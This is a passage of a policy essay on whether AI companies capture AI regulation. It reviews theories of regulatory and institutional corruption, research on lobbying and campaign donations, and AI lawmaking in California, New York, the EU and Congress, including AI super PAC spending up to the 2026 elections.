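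They admit that the test is strict enough to miss real capture, and its first requirement is especially hard to apply to AI. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. That would work for an agency enforcing an existing law, but it gives no way to judge whether Congress has been captured when it passes no frontier AI law.

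*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition of capture, drawn partly from a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. The policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence, but there need not be proof that the industry meant to harm the public. Both definitions exclude influence that leads to good rules and failures in which industry played no part.

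Capture can also take opposite forms. Stigler worried about rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Their example is federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mainly worried about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. An objector who predicts both weak laws and oppressive ones can be consistent, since a law can be easy on the leading companies and hard on their rivals, but each prediction needs its own evidence.

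The degree of capture also matters. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Evidence that an AI company influenced a law is therefore not enough to show that the law is useless or worse, because the capture may be weak.

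### Shared information and a shared outlook

Officials who want nothing from an industry can still serve it if they know only what its companies tell them. Of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, 15 described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention toward some problems and away from others or supply the standards by which regulators measure AI. Nine mentioned companies' control over information. These are the impressions of a small group and don't measure how often these tactics work.

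Officials may also come to think like the people they regulate. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people who belong to their own group or social circle, or whom they regard as their superiors. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked an investigator, Beim, to examine how it supervised banks. He reported "excessive deference", and according to ProMarket none of the supervisors seemed to have acted for material gain. Higher pay or the threat of prison would therefore not have addressed the cause. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the banks deliberately cultivated the deference and it harmed the public.

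### Dependence on donors

Institutional corruption is dependence, for instance on donors, that is legal but pulls an institution away from its purpose. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson (2018) says that it benefits the institution while undermining it, and that nobody involved needs a corrupt motive. Campaign donations are the obvious example, since candidates cannot run for office without money. Thompson concludes that reformers should find another way to serve any useful function the corruption serves, which for donations would mean another way to pay for campaigns.

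In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig defines institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" that makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose. He compares such an institution to a compass with a magnet beside it. The needle still moves freely, but it no longer points north. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he calls the form found in Congress "dependence corruption", in which politicians listen to their funders and govern accordingly.

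*Theories of Institutional Corruption* points out that the US Supreme Court takes a narrower view, counting only quid pro quo exchanges as corruption. Much of what people mean when they call Congress corrupt is therefore legal, and the bribery model explains little of it. With no penalty and no guilty conscience, pF + v is close to zero, but there is also no agreed price or promised act.

Lessig's compass analogy is hard to apply because someone has to decide what Congress's purpose is. A senator who thinks Congress should above all help American companies beat Chinese ones will not feel that AI donors have diverted her from that purpose.

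### Why a few companies can out-organise everyone else

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in 1965, and Stigler drew on it (ProMarket, 2021): small groups of producers can act together more easily than consumers can. Stigler's example was American oil import quotas, which cost the public about $5 billion a year but were worth only $2.5 billion to the industry. Spread over some 200 million Americans, the cost was about $25 each, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. If a hundred refiners had shared the gain equally, each would have had $25 million a year at stake.

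Small stakes are only half of the explanation. A person who joins a campaign gives up her own time and money, but shares the benefit with everyone who stayed at home. Even someone who believes that AI could kill her children knows that one letter to Congress will hardly change the odds. Frontier developers are few and rich, so each can expect its own lobbying to make a difference. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, infers that the big technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general laws on fraud, injury and contract, applied by courts. Such laws mostly provide compensation after the harm, which would be no use if AI caused human extinction.

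Stigler's own theory is less bleak, because he thought democracies act on "all strongly felt preferences of majorities" and ignore the mild ones. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI under control, so on his theory, political action depends on whether they care enough to vote on it.

Campaigners can also find allies among companies. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which made the laws respectable. Bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut, and they had money to spend on the cause.

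The free-market R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that developers face fierce competition, with quality-adjusted prices for generative models down about 80% since 2023, and would like rules that are expensive for smaller rivals. This gives them a motive, but Carpenter and Moss would ask what the developers did. A compute threshold also makes the strategy harder, because small developers fall below it. Opponents of regulation have a similar alliance, in which people who sincerely fear government control of technology help investors who want no rules.

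### Hard cases

Suppose an AI safety agency hires its evaluators from frontier developers because hardly anyone else can do the job. This would be bribery only if somebody promised a reward for a decision. It fits Thompson's idea better, because the agency gets expertise it needs but may lose some independence. In the model of *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2016), industry influence also brings regulators useful information, so an agency that refused all contact could make worse rules. Moves from the agency to industry are more suspicious. Carpenter and Moss describe a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that suited the industry and soon afterwards took a senior job with a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in that case but not proven.

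A developer might lobby for licensing because its founders believe that unlicensed AI could kill everyone. By Carpenter and Moss's definition this is not capture, even if licensing harms the public and benefits the developer, because the company did not knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues would call it capture if the public lost out. Their definition is better for judging a law, because a bad law does the same damage whether its backers were sincere or cynical. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition is a fairer basis for accusing a company. The founders' motives may also be mixed, since people easily come to believe in rules that they profit from.

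When an AI company funds a group that campaigns for regulation, no official receives anything. But the group may come to depend on the company, and Lessig's compass applies to the group as it does to a legislator. One test of its independence is whether it has ever asked for a rule that its funder opposes. AI money now supports super PACs on both sides, so anyone who calls dependence on donors corrupt when the donors oppose regulation has to say the same when the donors favour it.

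Finally, a legislator may oppose a ban because she thinks it would let China dominate the future. She is not corrupt by any of these definitions, even if AI companies like her vote. But donors may have backed her because she already held that view, while a rival who wanted a ban ran out of money. In that case, donations helped decide who held the seat without changing any legislator's position. Lessig would call this institutional corruption, and a researcher who looked only for legislators changing their minds after a donation would miss it.

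### Which stage each kind threatens

To work, a law has to be well written, pass, be enforced and not be undone by later politicians. Each kind of corruption does most of its damage at particular stages of this process.

| Kind of corruption | Example | Stages most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery in carrying out a law | An official sells early approval of a model | Enforcement |
| State capture by payment | A company pays legislators to raise the compute threshold | Passage, text, survival |
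| Dependence on donors | Party leaders never schedule a vote that their funders would hate | Passage, text, survival |
| Regulatory capture of an agency | An agency writes detailed rules to suit the leading developer | Text, enforcement |
| Shared information and outlook | Officials adopt a company's own test as the measure of danger | Text, enforcement, and passage if legislators think the same way |

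These categories overlap, since legislators who depend on donors can also underfund an agency. But a country may have honest inspectors and a compromised legislature. Hellman and Kaufmann report that a 2004 survey of business executives in 104 countries found little administrative bribery across the rich democracies but a good deal of state capture, including its legal forms. The United States did worse than Scandinavia on capture. If that still holds, an American AI law is in more danger from capture, both before it passes and in later attempts to repeal it, than from bribed inspectors.

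That survey is old and records opinions, and the favours of the officials it describes were mostly worth far less than the approval of a frontier model. An inspectorate that stayed honest when G was a few thousand dollars has not yet been tested at $900 million.

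## How far money and lobbying decide policy

The claim that Congress is captured depends largely on what donors and lobbyists legally get for their money. Political scientists have good evidence that donors get meetings with powerful people, but much weaker evidence that they get the laws they want, although few studies cover the very largest donors.

### Whose opinions policy follows

The best-known pessimistic study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking whether people favoured a policy change, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded where major interest groups stood.

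Gilens and Page found that the views of elites, interest groups and average citizens each predicted policy when considered separately. When they put all three into a single statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for el opinion, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, or practically zero, for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. If so, the eight in ten Americans who want AI under human control will get that only if richer people or organised interests want it too.

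Average citizens and the elite want nearly the same things. Their support for policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always move together, so it is hard to separate their influence with the model. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the elite. In more than 20% of trials, the method estimated that average citizens had essentially no influence. In the real data, he found 185 questions on which the two groups took opposite sides, and average citizens got the outcome they wanted on 47% of them.

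That count is cruder than the model, and it somewhat overstates the influence of middle-income people because they were more likely to want policy left unchanged, which is what governments usually do. But 47% is still far from no influence.

In earlier work, Gilens reached his conclusion by a different method, using only the questions on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this method runs into Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. In an invented example, policies that the rich like more pass 35% of the time when 30% of the poor support them, and 45% of the time when 50% do. Policies that the poor like more pass 25% of the time when 50% of the poor support them, and 35% of the time when 70%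 do. In both groups, policies with more support from the poor are more likely to pass. But if we pool the two groups in equal numbers, the chance of passing is 35% at every level of support, which makes it look as if the poor have no influence.

Enns thinks the opinions of rich and poor people are too similar in these data to show whether the two groups have equal influence, so he compares the public as a whole with interest groups. In his model, going from the least popular proposal to the most popular one multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22, if interest groups' positions stay the same. Going from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplies the odds by about 11. The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that public opinion and business both matter.

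We can't learn much about billionaires from this research. As Enns points out, a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns it was hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed, but replied that a study of the 90th percentile can't show it. The investors and founders who pay for AI super PACs are at the very top. The research therefore undermines the claim that voters have no influence, but it leaves open how much influence these donors have.

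### What donors get

In the 1970s the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in American politics if contributions buy policy. A company's political committee can give a candidate about $10,000 per election cycle. The imaginary developer in the bribery example stood to gain $900 million from early approval of its model. If $10,000 could buy favours on anything like that scale, every company would give the maximum to every candidate.

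Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) argue in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* that most political giving is not an attempt to buy policy. Individuals give most of the money, and they give more as they get richer, much as they spend more on other things they enjoy. Only one in four of the earlier studies that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed supported the claim that contributions buy legislators' votes. In their own analysis, they found little relationship between money and votes after accounting for lasting differences between legislators and between constituencies.

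Such studies are hard to interpret, however, because donors don't choose recipients at random. Money will look more powerful than it is if companies give to legislators who already agree with them, and may look less powerful if they give to undecided ones. A legislator may also favour a company that has never given to her because she hopes for a future donation.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used an experiment to test whether donors get more access to congressional offices. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 congressional offices and asked each to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. A random third of the emails called them "local campaign donors", and the rest called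 them "local constituents".

| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donors didn't get many more meetings, but they met more senior people. The second row is based on small numbers, 8 of 64 offices against 3 of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the word "donors" made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time. The emails didn't say that the donors had given to the legislator they were contacting, so an AI executive who has donated to a legislator would presumably get at least as much access.

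Nine legislators later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups, but Kalla and Broockman consider this too few to tell whether the meetings changed anything. They also can't say why donors got better access. Legislators may have wanted money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, did not find an advantage for donors in requests for public records from American municipalities. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, so they have less room for favouritism than legislators do when choosing whom to meet.

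Donations could also help a company by electing politicians who already agree with it. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) tested whether companies do better when a candidate they funded wins, which would also capture this kind of benefit. They found no systematic gain on average. In Kellogg Insight (2017), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, Spenkuch gives the example of energy companies that gave nearly $1 million to Trump's campaign and later got decisions they liked. Trump had vigorously supported the industry since the start of his candidacy, so nobody knows what he would have done without the money.

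Studies of share prices conflict on whether investors value companies' political donations. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found that after close special elections, companies that had backed the winners gained between 1.7% and 6.8% of their value relative to companies that had backed the losers. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be at least $1.7 billion, which is surprisingly large for donations of a few thousand dollars. Perhaps the donations reflect older ties between companies and candidates, and investors value those ties. However, *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examines regulatory decisions that immediately affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and finds no apparent effect on what investors thought the companies were worth.

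Small, capped donations from companies therefore don't seem to buy much policy on average. This is only limited reassurance about AI, for two reasons. First, the AI industry's super PACs can spend without limit, so they can threaten to spend millions to defeat a legislator, which a $10,000 donor can't. Even the Public Affairs Council, an association of corporate lobbyists that welcomed the findings of Fowler and colleagues, acknowledges that the researchers had limited data from after 2010, when the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision opened the way to unlimited independent spending. Second, a study that compares donors with other companies can miss favours to a whole industry. If Congress passes no frontier AI law, every frontier developer benefits, including any that donated nothing.

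### What former officials sell

Companies also hire people who used to work in government. This is part of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and the industries it oversees. Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress* reports that 86 of the 198 members who left Congress between 1998 and 2004 became registered lobbyists.

Lobbyists' clients might be paying for expertise, which would be fairly harmless, or for connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving door lobbyists* that lobbyists who once worked for a senator bring in 24% less revenue after the senator leaves office, even though they know just as much about subjects like tax law as before. The fall is immediate and lasting, and it is larger when the senator was more senior. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* gives the average loss as $177,000, with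 bigger losses for lobbyists whose contacts had sat on the committees that control taxes and spending.

This is good evidence that clients pay for a lobbyist's connection to a powerful politician, but it doesn't show what they get in return. They may be buying a changed clause or an early warning of what the senator will do, and some may be wasting their money. Lobbyists also keep three-quarters of the revenue after the senator leaves, so their expertise and other contacts seem to be worth more than that one connection. The seniority finding is worrying for AI legislation because committee chairs can stop a bill by not scheduling it, and clients pay most for access to them.

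### Why most lobbying campaigns fail

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) examined how often lobbying succeeded on 98 issues. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and the resources on each side explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), the researchers found the issues by choosing lobbyists according to the organisation they worked for and asking what each had most recently lobbied Congress about, rather than by picking issues from the news.

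According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, business groups had more money and more lobbyists than other groups, but this had little to do with who won. The outcome depended far more on which side wanted to keep things as they were. Political scientists call that side's advantage status quo bias, and one cause is that many people can each block an American bill.

Even if money has little effect on who wins lobbying fights, industry could still control federal policy. Existing law already reflects decades of lobbying, so an industry that likes the current rules only has to defend them, and a study of attempts to change the law will miss most of that industry's power. Money may also decide which subjects Congress considers at all. According to the Cato review, Baumgartner and colleagues themselves say that the problems of the poor are absent from the congressional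 agenda.

Status quo bias also changes what we can infer from the fact that Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that Congress is captured on AI. Suppose too that a captured Congress would fail to pass such a law 95% of the time, and an honest one 60% of the time, which is the failure rate in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Then the lack of a law should raise the 40% to

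(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 51%.

That is a modest change, because most proposals fail in any case.

### Blocking a ban and protecting one

Federal law currently lets companies build superintelligence, so the bias toward the status quo helps those who oppose a ban. Public support only partly makes up for this. In Gilens and Page's data, Bashir found that changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened within four years 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favoured by at least 80% of the elite. On this record, a ban with that much support would have roughly even odds of passing within four years, which is a long time to wait if dangerous systems are close. A ban may also be less popular than human control of AI once opponents have campaigned against it.

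Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, notes that policy changed on 40% of the 98 issues and that many of the changes were major. This gives campaigners a reason to have a strong bill ready for when Congress acts, instead of counting on a weak law being strengthened later.

Once a ban is in force, the bias against change helps protect it, because the industry has to get a repeal past the same obstacles the ban faced. How much this helps depends on how the law is written. If opponents try twice to repeal a permanent ban, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success, the ban has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of surviving both. If Congress instead passes a pause that expires unless it votes to renew it, and each renewal has a 40% chance of passing, the pause has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of lasting through two renewals. The 40% figure is an average over very different issues, so only the comparison matters.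 A pause may still be the better choice if Congress would not pass the law without an expiry date.

Compute thresholds raise the same problem, because they have to fall every year to keep up with better algorithms. If the law schedules these cuts in advance, the industry must win a vote to stop them, but if every cut needs a new decision, the industry only has to block that decision, and the law will weaken each year without anybody repealing it. Budgets and appointments also need annual or frequent decisions, so status quo bias does little to protect enforcement.

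### What voters notice

Gilens and Page could only study questions that pollsters had thought worth asking, so their data show how public opinion influences fairly prominent issues. Nobody polls the public on how an agency should count an AI model's calculations, and legislators hear about such matters mainly from people with a professional interest in them.

This suggests that money has the most influence on obscure, technical questions and the least on those that voters follow, which political scientists call salient. A senator who defies most of her voters on a famous bill could lose her seat, but she risks almost nothing by agreeing to an amendment that none of them will hear about. The studies above fit this idea but don't test it directly. For example, Kalla and Broockman ran their experiment with an obscure chemical bill and didn't repeat it with a famous one.

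An AI law contains both kinds of question. Whether to ban superintelligence is easy to understand and poll, so public opinion should have a fair amount of weight when Congress votes on it. It should have less weight on the definitions. Raising a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations changes a single character in the bill, but it would let a developer train for 100 days on 290,000 chips instead of 29,000. The Sanders–Casar bill's phrase "superintelligence precursor characteristics" leaves even more room to weaken the law, since officials could narrow it later in rules that few voters will read.

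Public attention also fades. Congress may pass a bill after a summer of alarming incidents, but agencies then take months or years to write the detailed rules, and companies keep following the issue after most voters have stopped.

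## How AI companies have influenced AI law, and the fights they lost

AI companies' record since 2023 roughly fits the idea that money has the most influence on technical details and the least on questions that voters follow. They have lost some high-profile votes and tended to do better when officials settled the details. The record is short, though, and AI companies have often fought each other, so one company's defeat was sometimes another's victory.

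### How companies reach officials

The policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 paper mostly described influence that doesn't involve paying officials, such as agenda-setting and control over information. Thirteen of the 17 named advocacy, and ten named academic capture, in which companies shape research by funding it or by controlling what researchers need. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

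*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, donations, private meetings, officials owning shares in companies they oversee, industry groups writing technical standards, and companies threatening a government with economic harm. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they saw, ending up with 249 instances.

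That total is less reliable than it looks. The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on no mechanism in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not settle. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs, and they draw no conclusion about whether any of these mechanisms changed a law.

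The total also depends on which articles were chosen. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had made of articles about capture, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

The list is also very broad, including companies that break privacy or copyright law and companies that exaggerate what their products can do. These may be serious wrongs, but ignoring a regulator is different from capturing it. Birhane and colleagues also found ten high-profile cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. This finding is small but probably the most relevant. In four of the American and British cases, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

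About half of the articles also contained an argument against regulation, most often that it stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Sometimes an official made the argument. Birhane and colleagues count it as a mechanism of capture when a government adopts the industry's framing of an issue. That could be right if officials have absorbed the outlook of the people they meet, but an official may also repeat an argument because she finds it convincing. Readers can't tell from a newspaper article which reason applies.

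Researchers have more directly studied one suspected channel of influence, public comments on proposed rules. American agencies usually have to invite these comments before they issue a rule, and companies might use them to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies understand. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

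This is mildly reassuring, but they counted what people submitted, not what officials believed. They also cite earlier research showing that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text of federal rules in general. If so, a company may not need much evidence to get officials to listen. Anyone can also read public comments, so a company with an awkward request would presumably make it in a meeting.

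### Europe's binding law and its softer details

Birhane and colleagues report that the European Union's technology bills, including those on AI, attract more corporate lobbying than any others. In late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a developer to protect, Mistral, whose shareholders and advisers included Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. The final Act instead imposes binding duties on these developers.

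Companies then had a second chance to influence the Act, because they took part in drafting the Code of Practice that the Commission used to spell out the Act's duties. According to Birhane and colleagues, the drafters diluted the code at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. Their account of the drafting relies on an article by critics of the code, so it gives only one side. They add that the Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. The rules for high-risk systems were then postponed.

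The EU postponed rules for AI systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, but its power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. For someone worried about extremely capable AI, those duties matter more because they apply to frontier developers. So lobbying in Europe weakened and delayed much of the law, but did not remove the part that covers those developers.

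### What California and New York took out

California nearly enacted a much stronger AI law than it has now. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Anthropic, which now campaigns for regulation, helped to weaken the bill by asking for changes. Legislators made some of them, including one that stopped the state from suing a developer over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

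Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He may have been protecting his state's richest industry, but the size of a training run is an imperfect measure of danger, and people with no money at stake made the same criticism.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the imaginary developer in the bribery example would earn in about two and a half hours, since its new model made $10 million a day.

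New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provisions after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, brought much of the text into line with California's law, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days.

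New York legislators voted in public for a strong version with a limited ban, but the governor and a few negotiators privately settled on a weaker one with a reporting duty instead. We would expect this if lobbying works best out of sight. A more innocent explanation is that companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones. Both explanations may be true.

### The attempt to override the states

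Most of the industry would rather deal with Congress than with fifty legislatures. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. By its estimate, a national law overriding the states' rules would leave the federal budget roughly $600 billion better off over the years to 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Still, companies that have to follow dozens of inconsistent laws have a real grievance, and a person can support a single national rule and still want it to be strong.

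In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed an enormous budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the freeze was in it and would have voted no. By the time the bill reached the Senate floor, the provision was well known, and governors and child-safety groups were campaigning against it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

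The margin exaggerates the industry's defeat. Senators had been negotiating a shorter freeze until the deal fell apart just before the vote, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, then voted to remove it. Some of the 99 senators who voted that way would probably have supported a compromise. Still, the freeze passed the House when few people had noticed it and failed in the Senate when many had, which is about the best evidence available that publicity matters in AI lawmaking.

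After losing in Congress, supporters of preemption turned to the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal fund for broadband. An executive order like this cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost funding can make the law expensive to keep, which may be enough to discourage a small state.

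In Connecticut, the trade group opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

The White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework it sent in March 2026. The House bill that came closest to one was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

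On 19 November, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a bill that would set a minimum standard for state AI laws instead of a maximum. According to Broadband Breakfast, any state law more protective than the bill would survive. That would deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption. Trahan has not released the full text, however, and a narrow definition of "more protective" could give companies back much of what they lost.

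### Two networks of super PACs

By then AI companies' leaders and investors were also spending heavily on elections through super PACs, which cannot legally give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

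Public First began a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. The condition may restrict less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives millions for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on politics.

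Both networks support candidates from both parties. They copied the approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Such a network can publicly punish a few opponents. It can also give smaller sums to many candidates who will win anyway, which earns their goodwill and makes the network look unbeatable.

Fairshake's results in 2026 show how misleading those victories can be. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If they had lost all 18, Fairshake's success rate would still have been 80%.

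The same caution applies to the AI networks' record in the primaries, because most members of Congress who seek renomination get it with or without an AI company's help. In March, AI and cryptocurrency companies spent heavily in Illinois and often lost, according to Fortune (2026). Yet according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed by the summer won their primaries, two had not yet faced one, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. Public First had taken part in 11 races and lost one. A few of these races were close, though, and Public First's $1.6 million probably helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

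### The race for New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York City in 2026. Leading the Future opposed him in the Democratic primary, and Public First supported him. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. Stan gives slightly higher figures for the race, about $15 million for him and more than $8.1 million against.

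Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents. The industry's spending therefore doesn't explain his defeat by itself, though Leading the Future would probably like other legislators to think it does. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the investors who opposed Bores did not replace him with a supporter of deregulation. But they may have made other legislators afraid to regulate AI. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile spending, and she can't be sure that anyone will spend $15 million to defend her.

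Candidates don't seem to have gone quiet about AI, as they would have if that fear were strong. After the primaries that day, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were far from silenced. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. But neither outlet could count the people who decided not to run or the bills that nobody introduced.

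The threat also brought in new donors on the other side. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, began giving because he thought a rich and ruthless group might frighten politicians into silence. By October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional and other races. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million.

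Meanwhile, Leading the Future was losing support. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Shortly before the general election, Sledge checked the records and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in that election.

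### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress in a landslide. AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to figures from White's tracker that Stan cites. That is a lot for one industry, but less than a third of the $250 million that Elon Musk, who controls an AI company, gave to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections, according to Birhane and colleagues. Totals for AI super PACs leave out donors like Musk, whose companies want many things from the government besides AI policy.

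Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive seat. By Stan's count, it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gave an earlier tally of nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats.

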